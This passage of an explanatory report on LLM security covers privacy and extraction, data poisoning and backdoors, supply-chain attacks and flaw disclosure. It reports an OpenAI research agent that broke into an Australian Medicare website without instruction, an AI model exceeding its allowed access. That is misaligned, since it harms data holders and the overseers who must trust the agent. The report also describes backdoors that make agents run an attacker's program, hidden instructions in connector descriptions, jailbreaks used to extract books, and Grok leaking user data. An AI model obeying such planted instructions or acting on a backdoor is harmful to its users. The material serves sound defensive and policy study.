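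Cooper and colleagues set two conditions for calling a passage extractable. The model must give it a higher probability than comparable text from outside the training data, and an attacker must be able to obtain it in a realistic number of tries. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs about 3/*p* tries for a 95% chance of success. An attacker limited to 100,000 tries therefore has that chance only for passages that the model produces, on average, at least once in about 33,000 tries.

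The second condition makes a large difference. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* by the first condition, but only 12.3% of the book was extractable word for word within 100,000 tries. Some memorised passages in the study were so unlikely to be generated that an attacker making a thousand tries a second would need several times the age of the universe to extract them.

### Why repeated text is more exposed

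Each time a passage recurs in the training data, the model's weights move towards it again, so a repeated passage has much more influence than one that appears once. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) summarises the early experiments, in which researchers extracted hundreds of exact sequences, some rare and sensitive. Later work found that extraction increases with repetition and model size.

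Repetition is a less reliable guide to what can be extracted from a model after fine-tuning, which is extra training on a smaller, specialised set of documents. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that repetition explained less than 24% of the variation in which personal details researchers could extract. If the accounting firm fine-tuned a model on client letters, it couldn't assume a phone number was safe from extraction just because the number appeared only once.

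### What researchers have extracted

*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) tested open models on 483 email addresses, phone numbers and internet addresses from their training data. Given the text just before each one, a model with 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable weights) reproduced 13.6% of them exactly. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7%.

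Outsiders usually don't have the text that precedes a passage in the training data, but they may not need it to extract personal information. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers gave the older open model GPT-J 5,000 blank email headers. Its replies contained an average of 374 different addresses from the Enron emails, a collection of real company messages in its training data. The researchers had to check each address against that data because a model can also invent addresses that look real.

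Commercial products have safeguards against this, with mixed results. In August and September 2025, Ahmed and colleagues tried to extract whole books from four of them. For the first Harry Potter novel, their best runs recovered 95.8% of the text nearly word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to jailbreak Claude and GPT-4.1 but not the other two. The settings differed between models, so these figures can't be used to rank them.

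Most of the attempts to extract eleven copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. A famous novel is also close to the worst case, since copies and quotations of it are common on the web. The experiment shows that safeguards in commercial products can fail, but it is weak evidence about whether a private letter that appears once in the training data could be extracted.

### Differential privacy

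Subramani and colleagues recommend removing personal details from training data, though any filter will miss some. Differential privacy instead limits how much a single record can affect the model, whatever the record contains. A training method *M* is differentially private if the following holds for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and for any set *S* of models that training might produce:

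Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely any result can be with the record than without it. At ε = 0, and ignoring the small allowance δ, the record makes no difference. At ε = 2, a result can be at most e², or about 7.4, times as likely. If an attacker thinks there is a 1% chance that a certain letter was in the training data, studying a model trained at ε = 2 could raise that estimate to about 7% at most. An attacker who started at 50% could reach 88%.

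In differentially private training, the software calculates how each record would change the model's weights and caps the size of that change. It then combines the changes from many records and adds random noise to hide the effect of any one record. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model with one billion parameters that used this method for all its initial training, at ε = 2. Each update combined about 518,000 records.

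A record here is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, not everything about one person. The guarantee weakens if the same text appears in several sequences, because ε is multiplied by the number of copies. Google's method could include a document up to seven times. For seven copies of a short letter, ε would be 14 and the limit would rise from 7.4 to about 1.2 million, too high to offer meaningful protection. In practice, Google detected no memorisation when it ran the standard extraction test on about a million training samples, while every ordinary Gemma model showed some.

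### What differential privacy costs

Noise also makes it harder for a model to learn what its developer wants it to know. Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, and with GPT-2, a 2019 model.

| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B, without differential privacy | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E, school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
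| TriviaQA, general knowledge | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Google estimates the gap at roughly five years of progress. Part of the gap may come from other improvements in Gemma 3, since VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 design.

VaultGemma also makes more things up than a larger Gemma 2 model trained on the same mixture of data. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had models write encyclopedia articles on science topics and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On average, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.3% for the Gemma 2 model. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, although it was older than all the Wikipedia articles in the test.

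A developer can apply differential privacy to fine-tuning alone, which costs less but leaves the original training data unprotected. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J on articles about recent AI products. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of the model's claims were correct. Afterward, 37.7% were correct without differential privacy and 31.6% with it (ε = 8), so the private version had apparently learned nothing useful about those products.

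Differential privacy suits the accounting firm poorly because it suppresses rare facts, including the client details the firm wants its assistant to know. The firm would do better to keep client files out of training and let the assistant retrieve them when an employee with permission asks.

### The 250-document study

Data poisoning means planting material in training data to make the resulting model misbehave. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters far more than their percentage of the data. The study was mainly the work of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much text.

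The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Larger models received proportionally more text, as is usual. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set and repeated every combination three times. The documents planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular trigger. Here, a trigger phrase made the model produce gibberish.

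The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. Larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution.

Souly and colleagues chose a backdoor that makes the model output gibberish partly because they could measure its effect without further training. Providers train a raw model further to turn it into an assistant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive that. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and more training on clean text gradually weakened it.

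They did plant a more dangerous behaviour during fine-tuning, training the model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. The number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025), another study of fine-tuning, notes the same pattern in several earlier experiments. But an attacker would have to get poisoned examples into the fine-tuning data, which is harder than publishing a web page.

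### From gibberish to commands

A follow-up involving two of the same researchers tested later training and a dangerous behaviour together. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) poisoned only the initial training data of three small models, then used clean data to turn them into agents that type commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run an attacker's program. The table gives the share of test prompts for which the agent produced the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

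| Parameters | Trigger is ordinary text in the user's own request | Trigger is a rare string in material the agent reads |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

The backdoor therefore survived clean training. Ordinary tests would not have revealed it, because the poisoned models scored as well as clean ones and almost never produced the command without the trigger.

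However, these attacks needed far more than 250 documents. The poison made up 0.1% of the training data, or about 500,000 documents. When Hu and colleagues reduced it to 2,500 documents, the rare-string attack on the largest model worked for only 1.4% of prompts, and they trained only one model at that level. These results don't show that 250 web pages can make a commercial agent run an attacker's program.

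The trend with size is still concerning because commercial models are much larger than these. Hu and colleagues expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but testing this would take a far bigger budget. Filtering the training data is also difficult, since the planted documents can look like ordinary prose. The researchers consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run and to limit its access. Both measures also help defend against prompt injection.

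### Model files and connectors

A company that runs an open model on its own computer has to download the model file. Python's older "pickle" format stores instructions for rebuilding data as well as the data itself, so opening such a file can run code that its author put there. The newer safetensors format stores only the weights and a description of their layout, so the file contains no code to run. Safetensors doesn't protect against a backdoor in the weights, and some models come with separate code that the user still has to run.

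A malicious connector can attack a tool through the plain text of its description. The orchestrator puts each connector's description into the context window to tell the model what the connector does. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) points out that this happens before the model uses the connector. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connectors, calls for the user's consent before each use, but by then a malicious description may already have changed how the model behaves, including how it uses other connectors.

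Securelist, a research site run by the security company Kaspersky, describes three versions of this attack:

- **Tool poisoning:** The description contains hidden instructions. For example, a user sees a tool that adds numbers, while the model also receives an instruction to read out a private login key.
- **Shadowing:** A malicious connector changes the definition of a tool from another connector, so that later requests pass through the attacker.
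- **Rug pull:** A connector works honestly until people trust it, and then turns malicious.

Approving a connector once gives no protection against a rug pull, in which the connector is maliciously changed after approval. A safer tool would store a fingerprint of the approved description and ask for approval again whenever the description changed. This check would miss changes to the connector's underlying program that leave the description the same.

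### The LiteLLM compromises

LiteLLM is an open-source package that lets a program use models from many providers through one interface. It often runs on computers that hold API keys for those providers, which makes it a good target for thieves. Attackers released malicious versions of it twice in 2026.

PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers the first attack, in March. Attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers download packages. They used LiteLLM's publishing token, which a compromised version of Trivy, a security scanner, had exposed. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that just installing the second version was enough to start the theft of credentials.

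Users downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times in about two and a half hours. People noticed the malware because a bug in it crashed their machines, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. Months later, in August, Ofonagoro's (2026) *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* reported that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations, and TechRadar's *Massive supply-chain attack sees terabytes of data* reported that stolen data had appeared online.

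The October attack began with a mistake in May. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, gives most of the sequence:

1. In May, LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. Staff noticed and removed the file, but they did not revoke the key.
2. In October, an attacker used the key to enter that tool and steal a token that gave control over all of LiteLLM's code on GitHub.
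3. The attacker used stolen tokens both to submit the malicious packages and to approve them, according to Arghire (2026), in *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack*.
4. On October 21, the company's own release system "built, signed and published" the malicious version, as LiteLLM later put it.
5. The malware ran whenever Python started on an infected computer, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. It stole credentials and, according to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), installed a backdoor.
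6. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models the accounts could use.

Criminals use such accounts to run models at the victim's expense. The package was on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The number of victims is probably lower, since automated systems can download the same package many times. As of October 26, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to this release. LiteLLM told anyone who had installed it on an internet-connected computer to change every password and key the computer could reach.

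### Signatures, provenance records and inventories

A publisher creates a digital signature from a file and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the file has not changed since the key's owner signed it. A provenance record is a signed statement of which source code and which build system produced the file. The table shows which problems users could detect by checking each one, if publishers supplied it.

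| Attack | Signature | Provenance record |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger replaces a model file on a download site | Caught, unless the stranger has the signing key | Caught, unless the stranger controls the build system |
| A model's own author puts malicious code in the file | Missed | Missed, unless someone inspects the source |
| LiteLLM in March | Caught, if the signing key was out of the attackers' reach | Caught |
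| LiteLLM in October | Missed | Missed |
| A connector's publisher adds hidden instructions in an update | Missed | Missed, unless someone inspects the source |
| A web page poisons a model's training data | Missed | Missed, though a record of data sources could help an investigation |

*LiteLLM PyPI Package Hijacked* (2026) noted that the March versions had no matching release in LiteLLM's source repository. A provenance check would therefore have exposed them. LiteLLM then adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones and gives users provenance records to check. This was a sensible response to the March attack, but it couldn't stop someone who controlled the release system, whereas revoking the leaked key in May would have.

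A component inventory, or software bill of materials, lists the packages and versions inside a product. Some inventories for AI products also list models and datasets. An inventory would not have blocked any of the attacks in the table, but it helps a company find out quickly whether one affects it. Many programmers had LiteLLM on their computers only because another package, such as CrewAI, depended on it, and someone who has never heard of a package won't react to news that it has been compromised. Speed matters because in October the thief was using stolen credentials the same day.

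Two simpler precautions would have kept most users safe from both LiteLLM attacks. A lock file makes the installer accept only the exact versions and fingerprints a developer has already chosen. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations in March had no such restriction and took the latest version. A "cooldown" makes the installer ignore releases younger than a set age, such as three days. It would have skipped both malicious releases, which were gone within hours.

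Both precautions can also delay urgent security fixes, so PyPI advises pairing cooldowns with a scanner that finds vulnerable packages. Cooldowns also work only if someone else finds the malware first. In March, PyPI received 13 reports from worried users. If everyone had waited three days, detection would have depended on the researchers who scan new releases.

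## How data scientists, security experts and regulators share what they know

PyPI learned of the malicious LiteLLM release in March partly because worried users reported it. Information about flaws in LLM tools is harder to share, because the people who understand them work in separate professions. Data scientists know how models behave and how to measure it, while security experts know how attackers work and where systems tend to fail. Regulators often know less about either subject, but they can make a company hand over information it would rather keep private.

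### A flaw that works once in 200 tries

Suppose testers find that one attempt in 200 gets the accounting firm's assistant to obey an instruction hidden in an email. The most resistant model in the Gray Swan competition failed at about this rate.

A data scientist would read one success in 200 tries as an error rate of 0.5%, which is low for software that handles ordinary language. She would want to know how precise that figure is, since if the tries were independent, the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01% to 2.8%. If last year's model failed 5% of the time, she would conclude that the tool had improved a lot.

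A security expert would call the same result an exploitable hole, because an attacker can easily send 200 emails. The expert would also distrust the average, because if the 200 attempts used different texts, the attacker now has one that works and can try it on every other customer of the same assistant. Dziemian and colleagues found that for every model in the competition, successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of such texts.

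Regulators have to apply rules such as the GDPR's, which requires security "appropriate" to the risk but sets no numerical threshold. One successful attack in 200 may be acceptable under that rule for an assistant that sorts newsletters, but it is hard to defend for one that can send out tax files. To decide, an official would need to know what the assistant can access, how often strangers write to it and what a safer design would have cost. Only the firm and its suppliers know this, and they may never have written it down.

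A more useful result would give the chance that an attacker who sends 200 emails can make the assistant forward a client's file. The data scientist can measure that chance, the security expert can judge whether 200 emails is realistic, and the official can decide whether the firm should have accepted the risk.

The professions also use different words for the same thing. Safety engineers commonly use "hazard" for what security professionals call a "vulnerability". *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of how people report flaws in AI, defines both as a set of conditions that may lead to an incident.

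### Where OWASP's voters and incident records disagree

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications gives data scientists, security experts and regulators a common list of risks. OWASP published the third version on August 4, 2026. An appendix matches each risk to entries in nine other frameworks, so a compliance officer and a developer can find the same problem under the names they already use.

Earlier versions of the OWASP LLM Top 10 relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. For 2026, the project also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI, according to ReversingLabs, a software security company. Of these, 6,639 contained enough detail for the project's classifiers to sort. Practitioners' votes counted for three-quarters of the ranking and incidents for one-quarter, because the project's leaders didn't want one noisy year of data to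 outweigh practitioners' judgement. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) describes where the votes and the incident data agreed and disagreed.

| Risk | Rank in 2025 | Rank in 2026 | Votes and incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Voters put it first; on incidents alone it would have missed the top ten |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | Agreed |
| Excessive agency (a tool with more access or freedom than it needs) | 6 | 3 | Agreed |
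| Misinformation | 9 | 7 | Voters put it near the bottom; incidents put it near the top |

OWASP says few prompt injection incidents are recorded because teams "fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database", as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. Invicti goes further and takes the low count as a sign that defences are working. The count can't show this, because it would also be low if most victims never noticed the attacks. The Gray Swan competition showed that attackers can hide an injection from the user. The agent's log may contain evidence, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

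Vulnerability databases also contain only reported flaws, and companies sometimes fix injection flaws without reporting them. The databases may list some injections under another category, since an attack that ends with a stolen file could count as information disclosure.

The voters therefore put prompt injection first. The experiments on injection support their judgement, though many people in the field also earn their living from the problem. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, works for the security company Exabeam, and OWASP (2026) names several security vendors among the project's sponsors.

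The disagreement about misinformation may partly reflect who voted. Security practitioners could see a false answer as a quality problem for data scientists to fix. OWASP argues that this view is out of date, because an agent can turn a wrong answer into a wrong action. However, the incident records could exaggerate misinformation for the same reason that they understate injection, since a false answer is often visible to the person who receives it and a silent theft is not.

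Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, disagrees with the advice to give agents less freedom. He told ReversingLabs that an agent needs broad powers to find and repair its own security gaps. His argument applies best to agents that maintain software, because an assistant that reads clients' mail has no such repairs to make.

### Why flaws in models rarely get a CVE number

A CVE record normally names a product and the affected versions, so users can check whether theirs is listed and install the fix. This works well for a package like LiteLLM but poorly for a model, because a model's behaviour varies from run to run and many other models may share the weakness. A provider can reduce the risk by training a new model but may have no specific fix to offer.

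Under CVE policy, a vulnerability must be a weakness in a product that violates a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and software, argues that CVE records usually shouldn't be assigned to individual models, because the vulnerabilities are in the programs that load and use them. A working group of the CVE programme takes a similar position in a draft playbook, according to minutes of the CVE Board. The security company Zafran reports an early conclusion of the group that an injection that only gets past a detector should generally not receive a CVE, while one that exposes personal data can. EchoLeak clearly qualifies for a CVE on this basis.

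This distinction makes sense for someone deciding which software to update. It is less helpful to a firm choosing a model, because no CVE record will show that one model is much easier to fool than another.

Even flaws in applications have sometimes gone unrecorded. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that a researcher, Aonan Guan, used prompt injection to steal login keys through three tools that work on code stored on GitHub. Anthropic reportedly paid him $100, Microsoft's GitHub $500 and Google an undisclosed amount. None of the companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, so people running older versions had no warning. A company can adequately fix a flaw without announcing it if it can update every copy itself, but these users had to know that they needed a new version.

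Companies sometimes assign CVE identifiers to injection flaws. eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that let attackers run their own code through an injection in a GitHub issue. Anthropic released several patches and eventually assigned the flaw CVE-2026-54316.

Most companies' written policies are fairly open to reports of AI flaws. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined 140 AI-specific vulnerabilities named in vendors' disclosure policies. The policies accepted reports of 91% of the flaws in AI systems and more than 80% of those involving data poisoning or model theft, but fairly often excluded some other model flaws. The larger difficulty may be finding the right place to report a flaw and getting the report to everyone the flaw affects.

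Longpre and colleagues compared twelve reporting systems run by AI developers, security organisations and incident databases. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields, only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Many AI researchers didn't know which channels existed, and they were less likely than security experts to have heard of the bodies that coordinate ordinary vulnerability reports. Someone who found a flaw in several companies' models usually had to report it to each company separately. Developers complained that most forms identify the model only by name. They also need to know its version and whether the person reached it through a website, an API or another company's product.

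As a remedy, the group proposes FLARE-AI, a single form that can send a standard report to several developers, coordinators and databases. They developed it with advice from 49 experts in 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It could save people a lot of repeated work when they report a problem, but it can't make the recipients fix it.

More reports will also burden the people who check them. Jerry Gamblin, then at Cisco, forecast about 70,000 new CVEs in 2026, up from 48,171 in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). Participants at a July forum held by the CVE Program (2026) complained of duplicates, false positives and flaws that AI tools had made up. The forum covered using AI to find flaws in all kinds of software, but an injection report can end up in the same queue.

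### The Grok flaw

Reporting a flaw to the right company may not get it fixed promptly. Rony Utevsky, a researcher at the security company Adversa AI, found that a malicious web page could make xAI's Grok send a user's personal data to an attacker when the user asked it to summarise the page. xAI had known about the flaw since June 2026, but Grok was still leaking data on August 20, at least seven weeks later, according to Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026).

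SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) also describes the flaw as unfixed, as does the OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor. SC Media relied on Ars Technica, and the OECD entry may be based on the same coverage, so the two add little independent confirmation.

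Willison's *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* quoted a similar, earlier complaint from a researcher who had reported several flaws to xAI in 2024, including ways to steal data. The researcher spent weeks answering xAI's questions, but xAI closed all the reports as "Informational", a label that usually means a company sees nothing it needs to fix.

If a company doesn't act on a researcher's report, the researcher can publish it, which warns users but also shows attackers what to look for. Many researchers give the company 90 days before publishing. Adversa published sooner, while the attack still worked. Publishing early is easier to justify when a company has a record of dismissing reports, but users could do little to protect themselves except stop giving Grok untrusted pages to read.

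### Who received the Gray Swan data

Joint testing lets developers and governments learn about attacks before criminals use them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and several AI developers helped Gray Swan design the competition's scenarios. Staff from AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also co-wrote the paper.

Gray Swan gave each participating developer the attacks on that developer's own models and on open-weight models, and gave AISI and CAISI the full set. The public can download the testing software and 95 attacks that worked on Alibaba's Qwen but on none of the closed models. Other researchers can ask Gray Swan to run its benchmark for them, but they don't see the attacks.

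Restricting the data is sensible because anyone who has a successful injection text can use it unchanged. But the restriction also means that a developer doesn't receive attacks on its competitors' closed models, even though many of these would probably work on its own models. The two institutes have the whole dataset and could spot such attacks and warn the developer, but they are not regulators and can't order a company to fix its model. The accounting firm can see only the published success rates, which describe models in simulated tasks and not the assistant it has bought.

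Gray Swan plans to repeat the exercise every quarter, which matters because attacks collected against last year's models soon become a poor test of new ones.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that holds statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages to reconstruct how long the news took to reach senior officials.

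| Dates in 2026 | Days | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 to August 12 | 54 | The agent obtained non-public data; OpenAI's security team later recorded the breach after reviewing billions of past runs |
| August 12 to September 10 | 29 | OpenAI knew about the breach but had not told Australia |
| September 10 to 15 | 5 | Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed OpenAI's email the next day and then confirmed the flaw |
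| September 15 to 19 | 4 | The news reached the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator |

OpenAI may have recorded the breach before August 12, in which case it waited more than 29 days. It sent its email at 2:42 a.m. to an address meant for tips from the public. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that anyone had accessed patients' records or personal information.

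The email described a vulnerability in a website, and the agency's security staff handled it as one. More unusually, an AI agent had exploited the vulnerability during a research task without anyone telling it to attack. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department (PM&C), found that the government's procedures worked for malicious attacks but were not designed to recognise a new kind of incident like this. It also called the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure "inadequate". Its proposals include temporary staff exchanges between the government and AI companies, which might help officials recognise similar incidents sooner.

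OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (September 28, 2026) and offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI should have alerted the government sooner, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. OpenAI now promises to report incidents immediately.

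Australia plans to make reporting mandatory and create a regulator rather than rely on that promise, according to The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026). A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident could have shortened OpenAI's 29-day wait, but not the 54 days before it. It could also discourage companies from looking for incidents, unless the law also requires them to monitor their agents.

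A legal duty does not guarantee prompt reports either. Services Australia already has to notify the national privacy regulator of serious data breaches. An audit described in iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* found that the agency had reported 117 of 165 breaches at least 50 days after becoming aware of them, which is longer than OpenAI had kept the agency waiting.

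### Lessons from aviation and banking

Aviation has a long-established way of getting people to report their own mistakes. In the United States, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics can send confidential reports of unsafe events to NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines and removes names before publishing anything. The aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, but not for accidents or crimes.

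Banks share warnings about attacks privately with other members of the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC), which the industry set up in 1999. Members can submit warnings anonymously, and labels on the material show how far recipients may share it.

Both methods could work for LLM tools. A report of what went wrong at the accounting firm could go into a public collection like NASA's once somebody has removed the names. The injection text itself would be safer in a closed group like FS-ISAC until the affected developers have fixed their products.

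An incident-reporting system like aviation's would need a host that neither sells security products nor punishes the people who report to it. AISI and CAISI have some of the necessary expertise, and so do the organisations that already coordinate reports of software flaws. Governments would have to protect companies that report promptly, but not those that hide an incident or leave a known flaw open for months. Companies would also have to keep records detailed enough to reconstruct an attack, much as airliners carry flight recorders. Those records are more sensitive than flight data. The log of an attack on the accounting firm's assistant would contain clients' mail, so a careless report could cause another leak.

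The hardest part of aviation incident reporting to copy is that pilots usually know when something has gone wrong. An employee can't report that an AI assistant has sent away a file if they don't know it happened, and even OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by reviewing its agents' past runs. A reporting scheme would miss many of the worst cases unless companies also searched their own logs for them.

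## What the technical standards require

Technical standards are one way to get companies to keep the logs they need to search for leaks. ETSI's baseline standard for AI security requires the organisation that runs a tool to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends analysing the logs. Several other bodies are writing security standards for AI, and much of that work is unfinished.

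| Document | Written by | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 304 223 | ETSI | Baseline security for all AI models and systems | Published in December 2025 |
| prEN 18282 | CEN and CENELEC, two other European standards bodies | Cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems | Draft; public enquiry from May to July 2026 |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | NIST | Security and identity of agents | Launched in February 2026 |
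| Agent Control Standard | A group of companies, now under OWASP | Points where a separate program can check an agent's actions | Version 0.1.0 released in May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies | How an organisation manages its use of AI | Published in 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | ISO and IEC | Guidance on security threats to AI | Still a draft in May 2026 |

All of these are voluntary, although a contract can make any of them binding.

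### ETSI's baseline standard

EN 304 223 is sixteen pages long and free to download. Its thirteen principles range from training staff to disposing of old models. ETSI (2025) counted 72 items in the specification that preceded it. ETSI built on a British code of practice, and one definition still refers to it as "the voluntary Code".

The standard requires a developer to assess security risks before building a system, keep an inventory of its parts, test it before release and publish a policy for receiving reports of flaws. A developer who trains on public data must document where the data came from. ETSI recommends recording each page's web address and the date of collection, so the developer can later check whether a known poisoned page is in the data. The organisation that runs the tool must test it again before deploying it and tell users where their data goes.

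ETSI wrote these requirements for every kind of AI system, so most are general. Under one of them, a developer who cannot resolve a security threat must tell the operator, and the operator must tell the users. No developer can fully resolve prompt injection in LLM tools at present, so everyone who uses the accounting firm's assistant should receive a warning about it.

ETSI adopted the standard on December 8, 2025, and gave national standards bodies until September 30, 2026, to publish it and withdraw any conflicting standards of their own. The deadline does not apply to companies. Estonia's catalogue does not link the standard to any EU directive or regulation, and a company gains no formal advantage under the AI Act by following it.

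### The draft standard for high-risk systems

prEN 18282 is meant to give companies that advantage. It would support the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The accounting firm's assistant probably isn't a high-risk system, but the draft allows other developers to use the standard too.

The draft released for comment, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines indirect prompt injection much as researchers do, as instructions that an attacker embeds in data the system later processes. Under the draft, a provider would first identify the system's vulnerabilities and the threats to it, then choose and test measures against them. The draft covers five kinds of problem at length: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. For each,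 it sets out ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control an attack.

Those five take up about eleven pages, while threats specific to generative AI take up about one. More of the draft may apply to LLM tools than these page counts suggest. For example, its definition of data poisoning includes tampering with documents that a tool retrieves, and its definition of a confidentiality attack includes extracting a system prompt.

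The draft leaves ordinary cybersecurity to other standards. This avoids duplication, but many of the worst leaks from LLM tools have had ordinary causes, such as a database that anyone could read. A provider could meet the finished standard and still leak every conversation through such a database. The general standards are also late. The first one to support the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, came out only on November 18, 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

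The draft also lets a provider use a different measure if a security technique is not "reasonably attainable", and justify the choice in its documentation. This discretion makes sense when techniques change every few months, but a regulator would have to judge whether each justification is adequate.

### How a European standard gains legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have mostly set broad requirements and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* and the European Commission's reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman describe most of the process for the AI Act:

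1. **Request:** The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC for standards that cover particular legal requirements. They can decline.
2. **Drafting:** A joint committee called JTC 21 writes the text. Experts join it through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend meetings and advise on the law, but they do not draft.
3. **Enquiry:** National standards bodies collect public comments on the draft.
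4. **Approval:** A formal vote normally follows, and CEN and CENELEC then publish the standard.
5. **Citation:** The Commission checks whether the standard meets the legal requirements it is supposed to cover. If it does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Once the Commission cites a standard, a provider that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity. The provider no longer has to prove that its product meets the matching legal requirement, and an authority that disagrees must prove otherwise. Suppose the Commission eventually cites the cybersecurity standard, and a recruitment tool that complies with it leaks applicants' data because of an instruction hidden in a CV. The leak would be evidence against the provider, but the authority would still have to show that the tool did not meet the legal requirement.

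The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, and an annex to each standard shows which clauses correspond to which requirements. Providers can also demonstrate compliance without following the standard. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard it considers inadequate, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

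Access to these texts is contentious because companies may have to pay to read a document with legal effects. The German standards body, DIN, charges at least €149.80 for the cybersecurity draft, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. Who sits on the committees is also disputed. In November 2026 the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, according to *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

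### Two missed deadlines and one finished standard

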